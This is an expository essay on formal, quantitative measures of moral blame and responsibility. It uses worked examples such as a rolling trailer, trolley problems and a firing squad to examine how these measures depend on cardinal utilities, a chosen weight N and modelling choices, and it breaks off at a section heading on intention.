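# Consequentialist and cardinal-utility assumptions in quantitative measures of responsibility and blame

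## What a responsibility measure takes in and what it puts out

A responsibility measure is a rule that assigns a number to an agent's or group's responsibility for an outcome or a loss. Philosophers and computer scientists have written such rules with committees, overfished waters, climate change and self-driving cars in mind. Many assume that blame depends on the outcomes of what people do. Many also assume that outcomes are better or worse than one another by some amount, not just ranked.

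Suppose an unattended boat trailer starts to roll down a slipway towards a swimmer, and two people see it. Marta could drive her van into its path, which would stop the trailer nine times in ten but would wreck the van every time. Jonas could pull the trailer's old handbrake, which would hold five times in ten and would require no sacrifice from him. Neither acts, and the trailer breaks the swimmer's leg. Marta had the better chance of preventing the injury, but Jonas had nothing to lose by trying. Most people would probably want to know more about the van and the leg before deciding who is more to blame.

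### The inputs

To turn this case into a number, a modeller has to list the acts open to each person, assign a probability to each result of each act, value the results in some way, and choose a point of comparison against which the actual conduct looks bad.

Choosing which people and acts to include already involves a judgement. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe joint action as a game, which consists of the players, their possible strategies, the outcome of each combination of strategies, and each player's ranking of the outcomes. They concede that the choice of game is not neutral. Suppose someone promises to water a neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. The reasoning that makes this person a cause of the plant's death may apply equally to the Queen of England, who did not water it either. She is not counted as a cause only because the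 modeller did not include her as a player. Similarly, if a modeller leaves the trailer's owner out of the slipway case, the measure cannot assign the owner any responsibility.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness, a number from 0 to 1 for how much blame an act deserves for a given outcome. The number depends on probabilities as they stood before the act, but these need not be the agent's own. A driver who has drunk several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may sincerely think a drug safe because he never read the warning about patients with heart conditions. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person should have had.

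If Jonas was sure, with good reason, that Marta would use her van, then he expected an injury with probability 0.1 if he stood still and 0.05 if he pulled the brake, assuming that the van and the brake fail independently. Pulling the brake would have reduced the probability of injury by 0.05. Had he expected Marta to do nothing, the reduction would have been 0.5, so his belief about her lowers his degree of blameworthiness. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, would not let this belief lower his score. They hold that because others have free will, a guess about what they will do justifies nothing, however much it may affect how responsible a person feels.

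Responsibility measures differ in how finely they grade outcomes. Heitzig and Hiller need only a set of ethically undesired outcomes. Braham and van Hees include a preference ordering in their game. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how good it is, because they need to account for what an agent would have to sacrifice to act better. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His inaction made all the difference to whether Tom died, yet people do not usually blame him for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula therefore includes a mitigation factor that lowers blame when the better act would have required a large sacrifice.

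Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the actual act with every other act open to the agent and keep the highest score. This is natural for blame but odd for praise. If Bob could have shot Tom but did nothing, he gets the full score of 1 for Tom's survival, because doing nothing is compared with shooting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure praise against a default, the act one would ordinarily expect, which here is doing nothing.

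### Causal models and counterfactuals

All of this presupposes a way to work out what would have happened had someone acted otherwise. Statements of that kind are counterfactuals, and a causal model is a set of variables and equations for evaluating them. For the slipway, let $M = 1$ if Marta moves her van and $J = 1$ if Jonas pulls the brake, and 0 otherwise. Let $V = 1$ if the van would stop the trailer and $H = 1$ if the handbrake would hold. The injury $I$ then follows from one equation:

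$$I = (1 - MV)(1 - JH)$$

The values of $V$ and $H$ come from outside the model, and the equation then determines the rest. Suppose that on the day the van would have stopped the trailer and the brake would not have held, so $V = 1$ and $H = 0$. Both people stood still, which gives $I = 1$. To evaluate "had Marta acted, nobody would have been hurt", we set $M$ to 1, keep the other inputs fixed and solve again. This gives $I = 0$, so the statement is true. Setting $J$ to 1 instead leaves $I$ at 1, so the corresponding statement about Jonas is false.

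Nobody knows $V$ and $H$ before the event, so we assign probabilities to their possible combinations of values and add up the probabilities of those in which the injury occurs. The total is 1 if neither person acts, 0.1 if only Marta acts, and 0.5 if only Jonas acts. Marta could thus have lowered the probability of injury by 0.9 and Jonas by 0.5. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula starts from differences like these.

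### Cause, blame and punishment

Suppose a mechanic discovers after the accident that the handbrake had rusted through. Pulling it would not have helped the swimmer, so Jonas's inaction did not cause the injury. His 0.5 stays the same, provided he had no way of knowing about the rust. Conversely, a person may deserve no blame for something they caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

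An action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw if she does not. The definition of causation they adopt counts Suzy's throw as a cause because the modeller can hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, and the bottle then survives if Suzy's throw is removed. But if Suzy was certain beforehand that Billy would otherwise have thrown and hit, her throw did not raise the probability of a broken bottle, and her degree of blameworthiness for it is 0.

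Theorists disagree about how closely blame should depend on causation. Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome only if the person chose autonomously, the conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. On that view, someone whose inaction played no causal part is not responsible for the swimmer's leg. Heitzig and Hiller, by contrast, argue that an agent who fires at an innocent prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded is fully responsible even if the gun is empty and the prisoner lives. A modeller has to choose between these positions before trusting any number, because the choice determines what the number measures.

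A responsibility score computed from the probabilities before an act is not enough to set a penalty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008), who found that people judge how wrong an act is largely by what the agent believed and intended, but also consider what the act caused when they decide whether to punish. If the trailer had missed the swimmer, Marta and Jonas would have behaved just as badly and their scores would be the same, but fewer people would want to punish them.

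### Looking back and looking forward

Backward-looking responsibility concerns what someone has done and goes with blame, while forward-looking responsibility concerns what someone has to see to and goes with duty. Heitzig and Hiller define a separate function for each. They represent a situation as a tree of decisions and chance events, then compute forward responsibility at a point where the agent still has a choice to make and backward responsibility at an endpoint, where the outcome is settled. One can therefore calculate how much the swimmer's safety depends on Jonas while the trailer is rolling, and how much he failed to do once it has stopped.

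The terms "prospective" and "forward-looking" are easy to confuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call their blameworthiness "purely prospective", meaning that it depends on beliefs held before the act. One can still use the number to blame someone for an act long past. They expect an autonomous machine that applies their definitions to focus on this prospective part, since it can calculate how blameworthy each option would be before acting. Philosophers also use "forward-looking" in a different sense, for theories that justify blaming people by the good it will do.

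### What the numbers mean

A responsibility score looks like a measurement, so we can ask what kind of measurement it is. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to their numbers leave them fit for their purpose.

On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order carries meaning. Any relabelling that keeps the order preserves that meaning, so hardnesses 1, 4 and 9 can become 1, 7 and 9. But relabelling can change which group has the higher average. A pair of stones with hardnesses 1 and 9 averages 5, more than a pair of 4s. After the relabelling, the first pair still averages 5, but the second averages 7.

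On an interval scale, differences are meaningful as well as order, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Every number $x$ can be replaced by $ax + b$, with $a$ positive, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Ratio scales, such as length and weight, also have a true zero and permit only multiplication by a positive constant, as when converting inches to feet, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as long as another.

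The type of scale depends at least as much on the method of measurement as on the thing measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that the Mohs scale ranks hardness by which materials scratch which, while other tests measure hardness on a ratio scale. We therefore have to look at how a given measure of value or blame obtains its numbers, rather than assume that either is ordinal by nature.

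Utilities are ordinal if they are on an ordinal scale and cardinal if they are on an interval scale. A deliberately crude measure can show why the difference matters in the slipway case. It equates a person's blame with the expected improvement that he or she could have made alone. The outcome with no injury and an undamaged van has utility 0, a wrecked van −6, the injury −10, and both together −16. Standing still yields −10. Marta's van would have yielded −7 in expectation (a certain wreck plus one chance in ten of the injury), an improvement of 3. Jonas's handbrake would have yielded −5, an improvement of 5, so Jonas is more to blame on this measure.

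If the injury instead counts as −20 and both losses together as −26, all four outcomes keep their order, so nothing has changed in ordinal terms. But Marta's improvement is now 12 and Jonas's is 10, which reverses their ranking and makes Marta more to blame. Changes that cardinal utilities permit preserve the ranking. For example, doubling all the original numbers and adding 5 to each makes the improvements 6 and 10, in the same ratio as before.

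This crude measure's output is also on a different scale from its input. The utilities have no true zero, but the blame scores do, because an improvement of zero means that nothing the person could have done would have helped. Stevens noted the same thing about time, where calendar dates form an interval scale and the periods between them form a ratio scale.

Leaving utilities out of a measure does not settle what its output means. Chockler and Halpern's 2004 measure uses none. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise it, a voter's degree of responsibility for a result is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of other votes that would have to change before this voter's own became decisive. In a 6–5 vote each member of the majority scores 1, and in an 11–0 vote each scores 1/6. A voter's degree of blame is the average of these scores across the situations the voter considered possible, weighted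 by how likely the voter thought each one was.

Averaging the scores makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. Suppose one committee member knew that the vote would go 7–4, another thought 6–5 and 11–0 equally likely, and both voted with the majority. The first member's blame is 1/2 and the second's is 7/12, so the uncertain member is more to blame. Now suppose we replace $1/(1+k)$ with $1 - k/6$, which ranks the situations in the same order and gives the same scores for 6–5 and 11–0, 1 and 1/6. The uncertain member still gets 7/12, but the other now gets 5/6 and is more to blame. If the scores only ranked the situations, we would have no reason to prefer either formula, and so no way to say who is more to blame. Stevens thought that averaging ordinal numbers often led to fruitful results and did not want to outlaw it, but he advised caution about the conclusions.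 Caution seems right here, because the conclusion is a judgement about a person.

Heitzig and Hiller measure responsibility in units of probability, but they doubt that the scores of a group's members sum to the group's score. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, many would hold each of them more than half as responsible as a lone gunman. Then either the group's score exceeds 100 per cent, or the members' scores do not sum to it.

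### Three claims called consequentialism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* states the view's core claim as "certain normative properties depend only on consequences". The choice of property matters a great deal for a responsibility measure. The claim may be that an agent's blame depends only on the actual or expected outcomes of its conduct, that the right act is the one with the best outcome, or that blaming people is justified by the effects of blaming them. People who call a measure consequentialist do not always make clear which claim they mean.

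Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness fits the claim about blame but does not imply the other two. It depends on the probabilities of outcomes and on costs, but not on the agent's intention, which they treat as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility. In their treatment of the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. By their formula, an agent who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for that one death, even though pulling it gives the best available outcome. A high score for a particular outcome therefore does not imply that the act was wrong. The score also does not depend on whether blaming the agent would do any good.

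A person can judge right and wrong by outcomes without judging blame that way. In an example from the encyclopedia, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident that kills the teenager. Some utilitarians judge whether an act is right or wrong only by its actual consequences, so they accept that buying the ticket was wrong. They call it blameless wrongdoing, because Alice meant well and could not have foreseen the crash.

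Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, further separates the rightness of an act from the praise or blame it should receive, which on his view depends on how useful the praise or blame would be. In one example, a man dives into a river in 1938 and saves a stranger who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong by Smart's standard, but a utilitarian who knows this should still praise the rescuer, because praise strengthens a disposition that usually does good. Smart also imagines that he has promised a dying friend on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, and that he gives it to a hospital instead. This does more good and is therefore right, but anyone who found out would do well to condemn him, because people rely so much on promises.

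That position is hard to reconcile with any score computed from the agent's conduct alone. If Marta is about to emigrate and Jonas works on the slipway every day, only blaming Jonas could prevent the next accident, whatever their probabilities and costs were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is an attitude towards the individual who did wrong, whereas a concern with good effects extends to anyone whom our responses might influence. In exceptional cases, that concern could even give us reason to treat a person known to be innocent as blameworthy. Theories that justify blame by its effects had lost most of their supporters by the end of the twentieth century. Some philosophers have since revived a milder form, which justifies the general practice of holding people responsible on the grounds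 that it tends to make them better moral agents.

None of the three claims requires cardinal utilities. Heitzig and Hiller judge responsibility by the probability of bad outcomes and assign no utilities. Using a utility function also does not commit a modeller to judging by outcomes in the ordinary sense. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, includes the argument that utility functions can implement theories close to deontology, the view that duties and rules bear on right and wrong independently of outcomes. For example, a modeller who thinks that breaking a promise is bad in itself can assign a lower utility to every world that contains a broken promise and use the same calculations as before.

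## Blame computed from probability and cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is the product of two numbers. The first is how much the act raised the probability of the bad outcome, compared with an alternative available to the agent. The second is a mitigation factor, which shrinks as the alternative becomes more costly. Their separate definition of intention uses the same utilities in a different way.

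### What the agent believed and wanted

The calculation starts from an epistemic state, which describes the agent's beliefs and preferences just before the act. It contains a set of causal settings, a probability for each setting, and a utility function. A causal setting is a causal model together with values for all the variables determined outside it. Once we fix the act, the model's equations determine the remaining variables inside it. A world is a complete list of values for the variables inside the model, and the utility function assigns a number to each world.

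In the slipway example, suppose Marta is sure that Jonas will stand still. She then has four settings to consider: the van and the handbrake would both work (probability 0.45), only the van would (0.45), only the handbrake would (0.05), or neither would (0.05). In each setting her act leads to one definite world, so she is uncertain only about which setting she is in. She could also be unsure about the equations, such as whether a trailer of that weight would push a van aside. An epistemic state can include settings with different equations, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume for simplicity that all of them share the same variables.

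### How much likelier the act made the outcome

Let $P_a(\varphi)$ be the total probability of the settings in which act $a$ leads to outcome $\varphi$. If the agent did $a$ and could have done $a'$, the probability difference is

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\bigl(0,\; P_a(\varphi) - P_{a'}(\varphi)\bigr)$$

For Marta, $\delta$ is 0.9, the difference we found earlier. If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, $\delta$ is 0 rather than negative.

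In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six strangers will die if the agent does not pull a lever. Pulling it would not help five of them but would cut the sixth person's probability of death from 1 to 0.2. An agent who does not pull it has a $\delta$ of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. Pulling the lever was clearly the better option, but failing to pull it does not make the agent blameworthy for all six deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to a prosecutor deciding which outcomes to charge a defendant with.

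$\delta$ therefore depends on how the outcome is described. It is again 0.8 for "all six die", but it is 0 for "somebody dies" because five people would have died anyway. Both descriptions are true of the same disaster, and the formula includes no rule for choosing between them.

As with Suzy's rock, $\delta$ is 0 whenever the agent was sure the outcome would happen regardless. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects to this using the example of a firing squad. Each of ten trained marksmen is certain the others will kill the victim, so no marksman's shot raises the probability of death. If responsibility requires a positive $\delta$, nobody is responsible for the killing, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

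Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a man votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway if he lost. They accept a score of 0 if the army is certain to succeed, but they doubt that anyone could reasonably be certain of that. This reply does little to resolve the firing squad case. Suppose each shot kills with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that the other nine marksmen all fail is one in a billion, so the tenth marksman's $\delta$ is positive but smaller than that. Very few people would accept so small a number as his share of blame for an execution.

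Beckers wants to keep $\delta$, which theorists of causation know as the Eells measure of causal strength. He thinks it matters more than the probability that the agent's own act causes the outcome, and he argues for this with the example of a bomb that has two switches. An assassin believes there is a 0.6 chance that his partner will turn on the other switch, which would be enough for an explosion. He turns on his own switch and makes the explosion certain. Because of how the detonators are wired, leaving his switch off would have been a cause of the explosion if his partner's switch was on. His probability of being a cause was therefore 0.6 with his switch off and 0.4 with it on. Beckers reads Braham and van Hees as holding that an agent is responsible only if he failed to minimise his probability of being a cause. On that condition the assassin would not be responsible, although he raised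 the probability of the explosion by 0.4.

Beckers therefore treats the probability of being a cause as secondary. He computes a degree of responsibility as $\delta$ plus a weight $\alpha$ times the increase in the probability of being a cause. For a marksman who was certain of the victim's death, $\delta$ is 0 and the increase is 1, so his score is $\alpha$. This avoids the objection, but the modeller still has to decide whether $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 1. Beckers's measure leaves out the cost of acting otherwise, since he thinks responsibility comes before blame and costs belong to an account of blame.

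### What the better act would have cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask the modeller to pick out some action-cost variables, which record such things as effort, time, danger and emotional strain. To find the cost of an act, we start from the world as it stands, change only the action-cost variables to the values that the act would give them, and see how far utility falls. Averaging over the settings gives the expected cost:

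$$c(a) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s)\,\bigl[u(w_s) - u(w_{s,a})\bigr]$$

Here $w_s$ is the world in setting $s$, and $w_{s,a}$ is the same world with the action-cost variables changed.

Marta's only action-cost variable is whether her van is wrecked. With the utilities used earlier, the world in which she stands still has utility −10 because of the injury. If we wreck the van and change nothing else, utility falls to −16, so driving the van has a cost of 6. The calculation keeps the injury, even though driving the van would probably have prevented it, because the cost is meant to count only what she would have given up.

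Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that changing the action-cost variables never improves the world, and that leaving any of them out never raises the cost. A reward for saving the swimmer therefore cannot be an action-cost variable, and Marta would get the same score even if a newspaper had offered to buy her a new van. Most people would blame her more in that case. A modeller who noticed the problem could deal with it by lowering the disutility of the wreck itself.

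### The formula and the weight N

The degree of blameworthiness for doing $a$ rather than $a'$ is

$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \times \frac{N - \max\bigl(c(a') - c(a),\, 0\bigr)}{N}$$

The fraction, called the mitigation factor, equals 1 if the alternative would have cost no more than the act done, and falls linearly as the extra cost grows. The modeller chooses $N$, which must exceed the cost of any available act. The overall score for an outcome is the highest result over all the alternatives.

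Take two people, A and B, who both stand by while an injury happens. A is in Marta's position and could have prevented the injury with $\delta = 0.9$ at a cost of 6. B is in Jonas's position, except that the rusty brake handle would have cut B's hand, so B could have prevented the injury with $\delta = 0.5$ at a cost of 1. Doing nothing was free for both. With $N = 10$, A's score is

$$0.9 \times \frac{10-6}{10} = 0.36$$

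and B's is $0.5 \times 9/10 = 0.45$, so B is more to blame. With $N = 100$, A's score is 0.846 and B's is 0.495, so A is more to blame. The ranking flips where $0.9(N-6) = 0.5(N-1)$, which is at $N = 12.25$.

| $N$ | A's score | B's score | More to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.129 | 0.429 | B |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.45 | B |
| 12.25 | 0.459 | 0.459 | neither |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.475 | A |
| 100 | 0.846 | 0.495 | A |
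| without limit | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |

A, B and the trailer are the same in every row, and only the choice of $N$ differs. The facts settle the probabilities and the utility function settles the costs, but neither determines $N$. It is in the same units as utility and is easiest to think of as the sacrifice that would excuse an agent completely. Someone who sets it at 7 thinks a wrecked van is nearly a full excuse for letting a swimmer get hurt, while someone who sets it at 100 thinks it is hardly an excuse. Choosing $N$ is a value judgement, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction in blame "somewhat subjective".

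The case of Bob and Tom depends on $N$ in the same way. Here $\delta$ is 1 because Tom was certain to die unless Bob gave up his life. If Bob's death has a cost of 100 and $N$ is 101, Bob's score for Tom's death is about 0.01, which fits the common view that he is hardly to blame. With $N = 1{,}000$ it is 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Bob is not particularly blameworthy "if we take costs seriously", which here means choosing an $N$ close to its lower limit. But because $N$ must be larger than every available cost, the score can never reach 0, so no sacrifice fully excuses an agent who could have made a difference.

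Because of the lower limit on $N$, adding a very costly option to the model can also raise A's score for not taking a different one. Suppose A could also have stopped the trailer by throwing herself under it, at a cost of 99. $N$ now has to be more than 99. If we choose 100, her score for not using the van is at least 0.846, whereas before we could choose $N = 10$ and get 0.36. Her score for not throwing herself under the trailer would be only 0.01, even with $\delta = 1$, but including that option means that the cost of wrecking the van excuses her much less. That seems wrong, because nobody expected her to throw herself under the trailer.

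Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect $N$ to depend on the situation. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which extends the formula to groups, calls it a "balance parameter". Letting $N$ vary makes some sense, because we expect lifeguards to accept more risk than passers-by. A modeller might use $N = 100$ for a lifeguard and $N = 10$ for a passer-by who had the same chance to help at the same cost. But the modeller then has to know how much more to demand of lifeguards before computing anything, which many people would have hoped to learn from the score.

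If $N$ varies, scores from different situations may also not be comparable. Suppose an assessor uses $N = 100$ for A's accident and $N = 10$ for B's, a separate one. A then scores 0.846 and B scores 0.45. If the assessor swaps the two values, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.495. To say that A is more to blame than B, we would need a reason for the difference in $N$ that did not already assume the answer. The problem is smaller within a single situation, since every agent and alternative can share one $N$, although the ranking may still depend on its value, as it does for A and B.

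### N and cost in a working system

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, built a system that learns probabilities and utilities from data and then applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. In a footnote they acknowledge that such a quantitative framework is implicitly consequentialist and that they rely on cardinal utilities. The mitigation factor requires cardinal utilities because it divides a difference between utilities by $N$. If we knew only that a wrecked van is worse than a cut hand, we could not calculate that difference.

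Hammond and Belle put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and set $N$ to 1 in most of the calculations they report, so a full excuse is a sacrifice as large as the whole scale. In one calculation they set $N$ to 0.762, which is 1.1 times its lower limit. If we applied a similar rule to A and B separately, we would get the strange result that the size of each person's sacrifice no longer affected their score. A's $N$ would be 6.6 and B's would be 1.1, so both mitigation factors would be exactly 1/11. The scores would be 0.082 and 0.045, in the same ratio as the two values of $\delta$.

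One data set came from a survey about variants of the trolley problem. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch that worked with probability 0.6, push whoever was on the side track in front of the train, which worked with probability 0.8, or jump in front of the train themselves and save everyone else. The system inferred how much participants valued each life from what they said they would do. If someone flips the switch when there are five people on the main track and one on the side track, their score for the deaths of the five is 0 when flipping is compared only with doing nothing, but 0.307 when it is compared with all the alternatives, because they could have jumped. Keeping the highest score means that people can be partly to blame for not sacrificing their lives, even after mitigation.

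In another calculation, there are about a hundred people on the main track, and the agent cannot tell whether the people on the side track are strangers or family. When the probability that they are family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the score for killing the family by flipping the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554, because $\delta$ has roughly doubled. The score for letting the hundred die by doing nothing falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because diverting the train now has a higher cost to the agent. Hammond and Belle think these shifts are to be expected, and the directions seem right. But people in the survey said what they would do, not whom they would blame, so their answers don't show whether 0.153 is a sensible amount of blame for letting a hundred people die.

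Hammond and Belle also define cost more broadly than the definition used above for Marta, as an act's negative expected utility over all the outcomes in the model. This agrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition if every outcome variable is an action-cost variable, but then the harm to the victim counts as a cost too. In Marta's case, standing still has an expected utility of −10 and driving the van has one of −7, so driving now has the lower cost. There is therefore no mitigation, and her score is 0.9 for any $N$, compared with 0.36 under the narrower definition with $N = 10$.

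The narrow cost concerns what it is fair to ask of the agent, while the broad cost concerns whether the alternative would have been better overall. On the broad version, the prospect of wrecking her van does not reduce Marta's blame, because wrecking it would have been worth it. A consequentialist about right action might welcome that result. But the Bob and Tom example was supposed to show that a personal sacrifice can excuse an agent, and Bob would not be excused on the broad version if his life and Tom's had equal utility.

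### Whose beliefs and whose costs

Blame can be computed from the beliefs an agent should have had instead of his actual ones. As we saw, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a drunk driver and a careless doctor this way. Suppose the drug kills three in ten patients who have the heart condition, and a harmless alternative is no more costly for the doctor to prescribe. Given the doctor's own belief that the drug is safe, $\delta$ is 0 and he is blameless, but given the belief he would have had after reading the warning, $\delta$ is 0.3. If we always had to use the agent's own beliefs, a doctor could lower his blame by reading less, and a driver could do so by drinking until he felt safe.

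Blaming the doctor for his earlier decision not to read the leaflet, using the beliefs he actually had then, might avoid the substitution, but it would often give too little blame. If he thought there was a one in a thousand chance that the leaflet contained anything that would save a patient, $\delta$ for not reading it is at most 0.001. That belief may have been careless too, but then we again have to ask what he should have believed.

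The probabilities someone should have had must be something like those they would have had after taking reasonable care with the available evidence, and these can differ from the true ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith, unaware that a third man, Black, would have persuaded him to shoot Smith if he had not used poison. If we give Jones the beliefs of someone who knew all about Black, the poison made no difference to Smith's chances of survival and Jones's score is 0. But in many versions of the story Jones has never heard of Black, and on the evidence available to him the poison made a great difference. The definition can be applied to any probabilities, so it does not specify how much care is reasonable.

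The same question arises for utilities, where it is easier to overlook. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate their definition of intention with an agent who can save both Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He assigns 10 units to each life, −10.5 to ruining the shoes, and −1 to the bother of rescuing anyone. Saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5 to him and saving George is worth 9, so he saves George.

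In the blame formula for Tom's death, $\delta$ is 1 because saving George left Tom certain to die and saving Tom and Jim would have saved him. The extra cost of saving Tom and Jim is 10.5, for the shoes, and $N$ must be more than 11.5. With $N = 12$, the agent's blame score is $1.5/12 = 0.125$. He is close to blameless because he cares more about his shoes than about a life. If he valued the shoes at a more ordinary 0.1 and $N$ stayed at 12, his score would be 0.99.

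If careless beliefs should not reduce a person's blame, selfish utilities presumably should not either. Friedenberg and Halpern allow an assessor to use either the individual's own beliefs, cost function and balance parameter or those that society considers reasonable, provided that the choice is explicit. But a standard set of costs can also be unfair. If the van is Marta's only means of earning a living, a standard price for vans would understate what she stood to lose. A fair assessor would probably want to correct for selfishness but not for poverty, and that requires judging which of an agent's preferences deserve respect.

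Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that real agents do not have complete probability measures and utility functions, that constructing them takes considerable computational effort, and that people would be far from agreeing on what a reasonable person's should be. They suggest using a set of probability measures instead of a single one, which might give A a range of scores. If the experts' estimates of A's $\delta$ run from 0.7 to 0.95, then with $N = 10$ her score is between 0.28 and 0.38, and B's is higher at 0.45. With $N = 15$ her score is between 0.42 and 0.57 and B's is 0.47, so it is unclear who is more to blame.

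### Utility again, in the definition of intention

The full score for the one death in the trolley problem would be lower if the modeller counted the five other deaths as a cost of not pulling the lever. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think intention separates the agent who pulls the lever from a murderer. They leave intention out of the score because they think it is unclear how to combine the two.

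They start from the idea that people who act to bring about an outcome would lose their reason for acting if the outcome were already settled. In their definition, an agent intends to affect an outcome by an act if, with that outcome fixed as the act would leave it, another act would have had at least as much expected utility. Sometimes another act is as good only if several outcomes are fixed together. The agent then intends to affect all of them, provided that no smaller set of them would have been enough.

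They illustrate this with Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis gets 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and −200 if he goes to jail, and he does not care about Sibella. If we add that the bomb is certain to kill both of them and that Louis has a 0.1 chance of going to jail if he plants it, then planting the bomb has an expected utility of 80, and not planting it has 0.

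If we fix Rufus's death, so that he dies whatever Louis does, not planting the bomb is worth 100 and planting it is worth 80. Louis would then not plant it, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If we fix only Sibella's death, not planting the bomb is still worth 0, and Louis would plant it. Fixing both deaths would also stop him, but fixing Rufus's alone is enough, so Sibella's death is a side effect.

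Now suppose that Louis wants both of them dead and gets 50 units for each death. Planting the bomb is again worth 80. If we fix only one death, not planting it is worth 50, so he still prefers to plant it. A test that fixed one outcome at a time would therefore imply that he intends neither death. If we fix both deaths, not planting it is worth 100, so he intends to affect both. This is why the definition allows us to fix several outcomes together.

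An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result that follows. A surgeon who removes part of a lung to cure a patient's cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation goes wrong and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended result is the one with the highest expected utility among those the agent considers possible. They admit that this sounds odd when success is unlikely. We would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win the jackpot.

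### The trolley on a plain track and on a loop

In the plain trolley problem, suppose the agent's utility is −1 for each death. Pulling the lever yields −1 and leaving it alone yields −5. If the man on the side track would die either way, pulling the lever still yields −1 but leaving it alone yields −6, so the agent would still pull it. If the five would survive either way, leaving the lever alone yields 0, so the agent has no reason to pull it. The agent therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the one.

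In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible here. $\delta$ for the man's death is 1 in both versions, so the blameworthiness score cannot explain the difference, but the definition of intention partly does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops in time. If we hold fixed that the trolley hits the man, he dies and the trolley stops whatever the agent does. Leaving the lever alone then yields −1, the same as pulling it, so the agent intends the trolley to hit the man. If we hold fixed only his death, leaving the lever alone still lets the trolley run into the five and yields −6, which is worse than pulling it, so the agent does not intend his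 death.

This conclusion depends on treating an outcome as intended even if fixing it makes the other act only equally good. In their shorter conference paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the other act to be strictly better, and by that standard the agent does not intend the collision either, unless pulling the lever takes at least a little effort. The conclusion also depends on the choice of variables. If the modeller uses a single variable for the collision and the death, fixing that variable stops the trolley whatever the agent does, and the agent then intends the man's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model is appropriate for someone who cannot even imagine the man surviving the collision. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it means that two observers who agree about what happened can disagree about whether the agent intended the death.

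The modeller also has to choose a reference set, which contains the acts to compare with the one done. In another example, a philanthropist, Daniel, values each school and each clinic at 1 unit. He can fund a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund one with 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Either programme has an overhead of 1, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6, and he chooses the first. Suppose the reference set includes the second programme, and we fix the 5 schools so that he gets them whatever he does. Switching would then give him 5 schools and 5 clinics, worth 9 after the overhead. Fixing the schools alone is enough to make him switch, so the definition implies that he did not intend to support clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, we have to fix both the schools and the clinics before he would change his mind, so he intends both. Halpern and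 Kleiman-Weiner prefer this result and often recommend comparing an act with the natural default.

### When intention needs cardinal utilities

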